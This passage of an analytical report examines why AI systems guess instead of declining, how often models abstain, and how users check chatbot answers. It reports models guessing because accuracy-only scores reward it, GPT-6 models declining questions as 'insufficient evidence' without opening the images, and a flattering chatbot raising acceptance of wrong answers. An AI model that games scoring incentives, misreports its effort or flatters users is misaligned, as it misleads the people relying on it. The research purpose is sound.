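The rule assumes that readers believe whatever they see. If they accept every right answer but reject half of the wrong ones, showing a wrong answer does half as much harm on average. A penalty of 9 then becomes 4.5, and the best threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, so a display that helps readers spot errors lets a system answer more questions safely.

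The rule also needs a usable confidence value, which an overconfident model such as GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't provide.

### Why systems guess

In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly and seldom declined. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

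Six months later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, offered an explanation. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student's expected score is highest if they answer whenever their confidence is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten influential tests reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Companies use scores like these to choose training data, methods and models, so they end up selecting models that guess.

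Models start guessing earlier, during training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Capital cities appear so often in the text that models rarely get them wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline, but the exam scores discourage this.

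The same four researchers tested the incentive in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four leading models from late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined if they disagreed. The figures below are derived from the published scores.

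| Per 100 questions | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 28, then 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 44, then 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 47, then 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 30, then 20 |

The check removed two to four errors for each right answer it lost. Yet it lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that ranked its designs by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in each question, so that models can guess only when guessing is likely to raise their score. With the penalty stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

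Companies also train models on people's ratings, which add to the incentive from exam scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Customers probably add to the pressure to answer, because they notice every refusal but few of the errors.

Another explanation for errors is that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, according to a proof cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The proof doesn't mean that a system has to give wrong answers, because it can decline to answer instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements.

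Moon's tests cast doubt on the proposed remedy, at least for small models. Moon stated the penalty in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, though, the models declined about as often at 0.5 as at 0.9, so they were responding to the option to abstain and not to the size of the penalty. The four leading models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so larger models may follow such instructions better, though still not well enough.

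Moon also trained one model to decline to answer, but whether it declined depended on how the prompt was worded. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to over 93%. A user who asks for a short answer could accidentally stop such a model from declining.

The alternative is to let ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon had each model rate whether its own answer was correct, converted the ratings into probabilities using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" instruction, the models answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. But when Moon set the conversion on one collection of trivia and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every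 question would have. A company would need to recheck its conversion whenever its users began asking different kinds of questions.

### How often current models decline

A test of abstention has to include questions that a model should answer, or a model could get full marks by declining them all. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a test that does this by including each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it.

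Recent tests show large differences between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures recall of facts and publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on investigating changes in land use with satellite images. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests financial knowledge with four-option questions about January to September 2026. The table converts their published rates into outcomes per 100 questions.

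| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| *EarthRecord* map questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| *EarthRecord* map questions, GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 1 | 58 |
| *FinCutBench*, GPT-6 Astra, forced to choose | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| *FinCutBench*, GPT-6 Astra, allowed to decline | 4 | Under 1 | 96 |

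Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the recall test, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't right. A model could reach 0% by never answering, so the rate means little without the accuracy figure.

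GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model can lose by being cautious. On the satellite questions that needed a map, its approach beats Sonnet 5.5's only if an error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. On the financial questions, declining beat guessing once that ratio exceeded about 1.1. Many of the 54 right answers under forced choice were probably lucky, since choosing at random among the four options would produce 25, and chatbot users don't normally supply options.

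Some abstentions in *EarthRecord* came from lack of effort. Across a broader set of satellite questions, GPT-6 Astra and two related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, declined to answer in 30% to 43% of runs, mostly without opening an image. Terra declined 28 questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those correctly every time. A user who read "insufficient evidence" would assume that the model had looked at the images.

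Models generally did better when the evidence was missing. On 12 *EarthRecord* questions with no adequate evidence, ten models each declined in at least 30 of 36 runs. Kimi K2.5 declined in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

### Marking, removing and blurring doubtful claims

A long answer is usually partly right, so refusing to give any of it would withhold the correct parts too. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared several ways of treating only the doubtful claims. Their 148 participants, all employees of one company, took the role of journalists and read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the individual claims were wrong. Each biography linked to the person's Wikipedia page.

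One group saw the original text. For the others, the researchers marked the wrong claims in orange, marked the right claims in blue, replaced the wrong claims with "[..]", or made the wrong claims vague. In their example, "Paris in 1950" became "another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

| Treatment | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
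|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Wrong claims marked | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Right claims marked | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Wrong claims removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Wrong claims made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People judged statements more accurately when text was removed or blurred than when it was marked in orange. With about 30 people per group, neither removing nor blurring text was clearly better than leaving it unchanged. The low score for marking is puzzling, because the orange marked exactly the right words. Perhaps people relied on the marks instead of checking, but the drop in link use could be chance. Do and Geyer also cite a study in which participants were confused that an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

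The experiment gave hiding an important advantage, because human annotators had identified the wrong claims, so the system never removed a correct one. A participant who couldn't find a statement in the shortened biography could safely judge it false. In a real product, the system might also withhold correct claims, and readers who reasoned the same way would judge those false.

Vague wording also hides the fact that something is missing, while "[..]" at least shows a gap. In interviews before the experiment, most participants preferred this marker to a longer note explaining that the system had removed text because of uncertainty. They wanted to know about the removal without the clutter. A product could show the explanation when readers hover over the marker.

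### Refusals that offer something else

A system that declines a whole question can still offer a next step. Wester and colleagues, as summarised by Do and Geyer, found that people were less frustrated by a refusal that suggested a related topic than by a plain apology. But users may mistake related material for an answer, as some evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* apparently did.

A "nothing found" page could reduce that danger by reporting the failed search separately from the alternatives. For the badger saying, it might report that no page in the index contained the phrase, then list the closest pages and the words each one lacks. Google's August 2022 notice worked roughly like this for weak results. The page would need to state what the system had searched, because a phrase missing from a company's own files could still appear on the wider web. Researchers haven't yet compared such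 a page with a generated refusal, so its advantage is a reasonable guess based on how the old results page worked.

A system could also decline to answer but show its best guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. The AI deferred to people when it estimated that its prediction was unreliable. People judged those photographs more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. This makes sense, because the AI's guesses on these photographs were poor, and a poor guess can still sway people.

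This supports leaving the guess out of a refusal when the reader can examine the evidence directly, as a doctor can with a scan. The case is weaker for chatbots, because someone who asks for the date of an obscure treaty has no evidence to examine, and a doubtful date at least gives them something to search for.

### Asking before answering

If the question is unclear, the system can ask what the user meant, which should lead to a better answer but can also make users less careful with it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 people who each planned three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses each broke one stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that the person needed within a week.

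| | Faulty responses accepted unchanged | Correct responses accepted unchanged | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifying questions | 39% | 61% | 81 seconds |
| Clarifying questions | 52% | 76% | 55 seconds |

If we count a request for changes as a rejection, d′, which measures how well people told correct responses from incorrect ones, rises only from 0.56 to 0.66, while c, which measures their tendency to accept responses, rises from 0 to 0.38. The questions therefore mostly made people more willing to accept responses, whether or not they were correct. The calculation is rough, because people sometimes asked for changes to a correct response out of personal taste.

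People were also less likely to notice an error in the part of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these responses, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. If the assistant had asked who would install the lock and then followed their choice, people apparently assumed that it had also handled the delivery date correctly.

Zheng and colleagues planted the same errors in both groups, so they didn't measure how many errors clarifying questions prevent. Acceptance of faulty responses rose from 39% to 52% with clarifying questions, so the questions would have to prevent a quarter of the errors to keep users from accepting more mistakes than before. That seems achievable when a request is ambiguous, but less likely when an assistant asks questions routinely.

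### Whether the remaining answers look safer

Users may see a system that sometimes declines as careful and then trust its other answers too much. The closest evidence comes from warnings on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group did. People seem to have inferred that unmarked headlines had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

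Not every experiment has found this effect. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, detected no change in how accurate people thought untagged headlines were when others carried a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag. The effect probably depends on how people think headlines are checked. Abstention may also work differently from a warning, because a user who asks one question sees either an answer or a refusal, not both.

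Some extra trust is also justified. In the invented example, 78% of the answers are right without a threshold and 96% are right with a threshold of 0.9. Suppose users accept half of the 22 errors, or 11, when the system answers everything. With a threshold of 0.5, 14 errors remain, and users would have to accept more than 79% of them to accept more errors than before. With a threshold of 0.9, only two errors remain, so even users who trusted every answer would accept two errors instead of 11.

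The objection is therefore strongest against systems that rarely decline, or that decline for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A chatbot that refuses medical questions on policy grounds but guesses at everything else could look cautious without being more reliable on the questions it answers.

Do and Geyer's results give limited reassurance. Trust rose when they removed the wrong claims, as it should have, and people opened the link about as often as before. But the researchers removed every error, so the experiment can't show how readers would have treated one that remained.

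In partial answers, a product could mark the claims it has checked as well as those it doubts, as with the verified headlines. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) compared colouring every phrase by how factual it was with marking only the phrases below a threshold. People preferred and trusted the version with every phrase coloured. That version also lets readers tell a claim that scored well from one that wasn't scored, but these preference and trust ratings don't show whether it helps people catch errors.

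### The cost of withheld answers

The threshold rule gives every abstention a score of zero, but a refusal can be worth more or less than that. Let b be the value of what the user gets from the refusal, measured in right answers, and let k again be the cost of an error. The system should then answer only if:

p > (k + b) ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 9 and b at 0, the threshold is 0.9. If the refusal page lists documents in which users often find the answer, b might be 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.95. If the refusal wastes users' time and doesn't help them find the answer, b might be −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.85. Improving the refusal page therefore lets a system decline more of the questions it is unsure about without leaving its users worse off.

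No single threshold suits both the film question and the medicine question. A product could set its threshold by subject, but software would have to classify which questions are serious, and users don't always say why they are asking.

Do and Geyer suggest letting readers point at a gap to see the hidden text. This would give correct answers back to readers willing to check them, but it would also bring back the errors. At a threshold of 0.9 in the invented example, 20 of the 50 withheld answers are wrong, compared with two of the 50 displayed, so readers would have to trust the hidden text far less than the rest of the page.

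## How often people check, and what makes them check more

A link, a quotation or a warning usually exposes an error only to readers who check. People report checking far more often than their browsing records show.

### What people report

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers and 39 said they never did. The other 947 said they verified some of the time, which could mean anything from most answers to very few.

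Other questions in the survey suggest that people check inconsistently. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 3.41 with a statement about often double-checking answers and 3.12 with one about checking only when something seems obviously false. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint, even though the statements are nearly opposites. The most common ways of checking were searching online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written. Few people compared several chatbots or asked one for a confidence rating.

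When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for their own purposes, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on, and 38.9% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. About 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month, though they could only report errors they had noticed.

### Clicks on sources

People opened a link cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages that had one, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025). They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. It repeated their 68,879 Google searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary, and about 18% did.

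The 1% figure is probably a little low. Pew counted only the first three cited links and only the next page a person visited, and some summaries may have changed between March and April. But the true rate would have to be many times higher for checking to be common.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data further, adjusting for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. People still clicked fewer results on pages with summaries. This result can't prove that summaries reduce clicking, because Google decides which searches get one.

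Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension for two weeks. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 used Google as usual, and the rest got AI Mode for every search.

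| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search (excluding adverts) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, so the summaries almost certainly caused the difference. People without summaries rated their search experience just as highly, and over 95% in each group noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with a summary, people opened about three cited links per 100 such searches. This is higher than Pew's rate, perhaps because the extension recorded clicks directly and the participants were all active desktop users.

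Some of the lost clicks were not checks, because without a summary people often have to open a page to get any answer. But people who stop at the summary miss the chance to notice that two pages disagree.

Chatbot users rarely visit outside sites either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. As far as the records show, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it over the ten months, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google.

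The two rates can't be compared directly, because a ChatGPT session can include many questions while a Google query is a single search. Many sessions also involve tasks such as drafting an email, where ChatGPT doesn't search the web and there may be no links to open. And if someone copies a claim from ChatGPT into a new search, the records don't connect that search to the chatbot.

### Questions and objections in real conversations

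Users can also check an answer by replying to the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from publicly shared conversations and from a collection that ChatGPT users had agreed to join. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each of these replies as accepting the answer, checking it (such as "What is your source?") or disputing it.

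Users checked or disputed 28.7% of these answers. This overstates how often people question answers in general, because the data include only answers that users replied to, which leaves out anyone who read one answer and left.

Of the answers analysed, 31.9% were flagged as invoking an outside authority, such as research or experts. When Biswas and Lin reviewed a small sample, only about two-thirds of the flagged appeals were real, which lowers the share to roughly 21%. An explicit web address appeared in 1.33% of answers, though users may have seen more links, because the saved conversations don't preserve all of them. Even Perplexity, which is known for its citations, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its saved answers. Still, answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a link.

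Expressions of uncertainty made little difference. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. In technical help, checking was 8% higher and disputing was 14% lower. When people were seeking information, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.8 times as high after a refusal, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 2.9 times as high. People who think a question is answerable may well object to a refusal, even when refusing was right.

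The type of conversation predicted these reactions somewhat better than the features of an answer did, though neither predicted them well. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed an unusually large share of answers in 14.0% of conversations that began with technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing. This is probably because users often test technical advice immediately. If a suggested command fails, the user knows that something is wrong without looking for a source.

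The records don't show whether users clicked a link or searched elsewhere. Someone who confirmed an answer on another site and continued without mentioning it counts as having accepted it. The records also don't show whether the answer was right, so a user who disputed it may have caught an error or rejected a correct answer. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

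### When web search is one click away

An experiment can fill some of these gaps, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, open a Google search with a button, or use any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

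People differed sharply in how often they checked. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. This is far more checking than the click records show, probably because every question came with a search button and participants knew the extension was recording their visits.

People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They visited one more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. It helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones.

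Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of visiting a non-AI website were about one-fifteenth as high for someone with moderately high trust (one standard deviation above average) as for someone with average trust. Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Low trust may therefore be partly a result of checking, because people who checked could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong.

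People who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check answers, but they got better results when the chatbot was wrong. Their knowledge may have helped them judge what they found.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so this result doesn't show that web search is generally useless for checking. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which does have the most but is a French territory, not a country. A reader could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the error, so opening a page was less likely than usual to expose it.

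Half the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They had about twice the odds of agreeing with wrong answers as the other participants. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large, so the simplest interpretation is that warmth made people readier to accept any answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect across all answers could be due to chance.

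### Standing disclaimers and highlighting

The easiest way to prompt people to check is a fixed reminder under every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

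A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw advice with red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning that led to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

Bo and colleagues' main measure was the rate at which people adopted good advice divided by the rate at which they adopted bad advice. The disclaimer was the only design that clearly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions. The ratio can mislead because it rises when people simply become more doubtful. Suppose people adopt 80% of good advice and 40% of bad, a ratio of 2. If they grow more doubtful but no better at telling good advice from bad (their d′ stays at 1.1), they might adopt 50% of good advice and 14% of bad, a ratio of about 3.6. Greater doubt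 doesn't seem to explain the disclaimer's result, since people who saw it adopted more good advice as well as less bad advice.

Even so, this is weak evidence for standing disclaimers, because it comes from two questions and the benefit did not appear on the jars. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, so nobody had time to get used to the message. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a repeated warning, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. A disclaimer adds almost no time or annoyance, but showing the same one under every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

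Highlighting helped people resist bad advice on the logic questions. It also seemed to make them reject more good advice there, though that change could be due to chance. On the jar estimates, highlighting clearly made people less likely to adopt good advice in full. It also lowered people's opinion of the advice. Leaving out the final answer helped people resist bad advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. With the jars, some may have ignored good advice because they didn't want to do the arithmetic.

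### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues compared these designs with an ordinary display that showed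 the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary display and 67% with the forcing designs. That five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but it would matter in a product that is usually right. If 5% of the AI's answers were wrong, then out of every 1,000 decisions, the forcing designs would produce about 10 more correct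 ones where the AI was wrong and about 48 fewer where it was right.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary display (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with the forcing designs, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might end up with one that helps users catch fewer errors.

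The benefit was also larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The share of them who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

The experiment found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, but they would have different drawbacks in a chatbot. Requiring users to give an answer first would irritate someone who asked when something happened because they didn't know. A button that reveals the AI's answer adds little to a chatbot, where the user has already asked for one, but a search engine could use it to keep a summary hidden until the user asks for it.

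A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 answers adds up to 500 minutes. If 50 of those answers are wrong and the wait alone achieves the 16-point drop in overreliance, users accept eight fewer errors, which is about an hour of waiting per error prevented. A product could instead delay only doubtful answers. The hypothetical detector from the discussion of warnings flagged 130 answers, 35 of them wrong. If delays worked equally well on those answers, they would prevent between five and six errors, with about 12 minutes of waiting for each.

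Prompting people to think also doesn't necessarily lead them to outside evidence. The step-by-step confidence scores in the medical experiment gave people more to examine but made them open fewer links. Removing Google's summaries led people to visit more websites without making them less satisfied. Placing a summary below the results might have a similar effect. In Agarwal and Sen's data, summaries lower on the page made no difference to clicks, although Google may put them there for a different kind of question.

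### Asking a second model

Another model can read several sources and reply in seconds, so asking it for a second opinion takes less effort than searching the web. In an experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted more AI sources, including other chatbots and Google's summaries, were more accurate on average, and concluded that checking with other AI tools can be an alternative to web search.

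In the study's own analysis, a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so the people who sought second opinions may simply have been better at the task. The link between consulting more sources and accuracy was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. In those cases, a second model that agrees helps people accept a correct answer, but it doesn't help them catch an error.

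A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 wrong answers per 1,000, and a second model repeats 20 of them and contradicts 30. It also contradicts 40 of the 950 right answers. If users check whenever the models disagree, they check 70 answers and can find 30 errors, which is an efficient use of their time. But the other 20 errors now appear confirmed, because both models gave the same wrong answer.

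Without a second opinion, users who accept half of all errors would accept 25 of the 50. If apparent confirmation leads them to accept 80% of the 20 repeated errors, they accept 16 of those. The second opinion then reduces the total number of errors they accept only if they accept fewer than nine of the 30 contradicted errors. Both models are more likely to make the same error when it is a popular misconception or when they retrieve the same web pages.

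### When skipping a check is reasonable

People who skip checks may be choosing sensibly. Buçinca and colleagues note that mental shortcuts serve people well in most everyday decisions. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that almost 90% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, which is more than anyone could check.

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

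loss from an error > time needed to check ÷ (chance the answer is wrong × chance the check corrects it)

The loss here is measured in time, so an error that wastes someone's afternoon counts as a few hours. Suppose a check takes two minutes and corrects half of the errors.

| Chance the answer is wrong | Smallest loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 80 minutes |
| 1% | 6 hours 40 minutes |

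By this rule, the medicine question is worth checking even when errors are very rare, but the film question almost never is. As models improve, fewer answers are worth checking, but people who rarely see errors also get worse at noticing them.

The same reasoning applies to Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for each correct answer, so the bonus equalled 29 seconds' pay. Even if they had known that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a check that always found the right answer would have earned them only about 14 seconds' pay on average. The 63 people who never visited an ordinary website may have relied on the chatbot too much, but they had little financial reason to check its answers.

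The rule is harder to apply in everyday use, because readers don't know the chance that a particular answer is wrong. A chatbot's general record is a poor guide to its accuracy on an unusual question. Some readers may not know that the rule applies. AI Overviews reach over two billion people, and Xu and colleagues point out that they may not realise AI generated the text. The loss may also fall on someone other than the reader, for example when a parent passes on a wrong dose or an employee puts a false figure in a report.

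To skip checks selectively, people would also have to notice which answers deserve attention. In the survey, many people said high stakes prompted them to check. In the experiment, where the stakes were equally low for every question, most people either checked ordinary websites every time or never did. The experiment can't show whether the people who never checked would have checked on a question about medicine.
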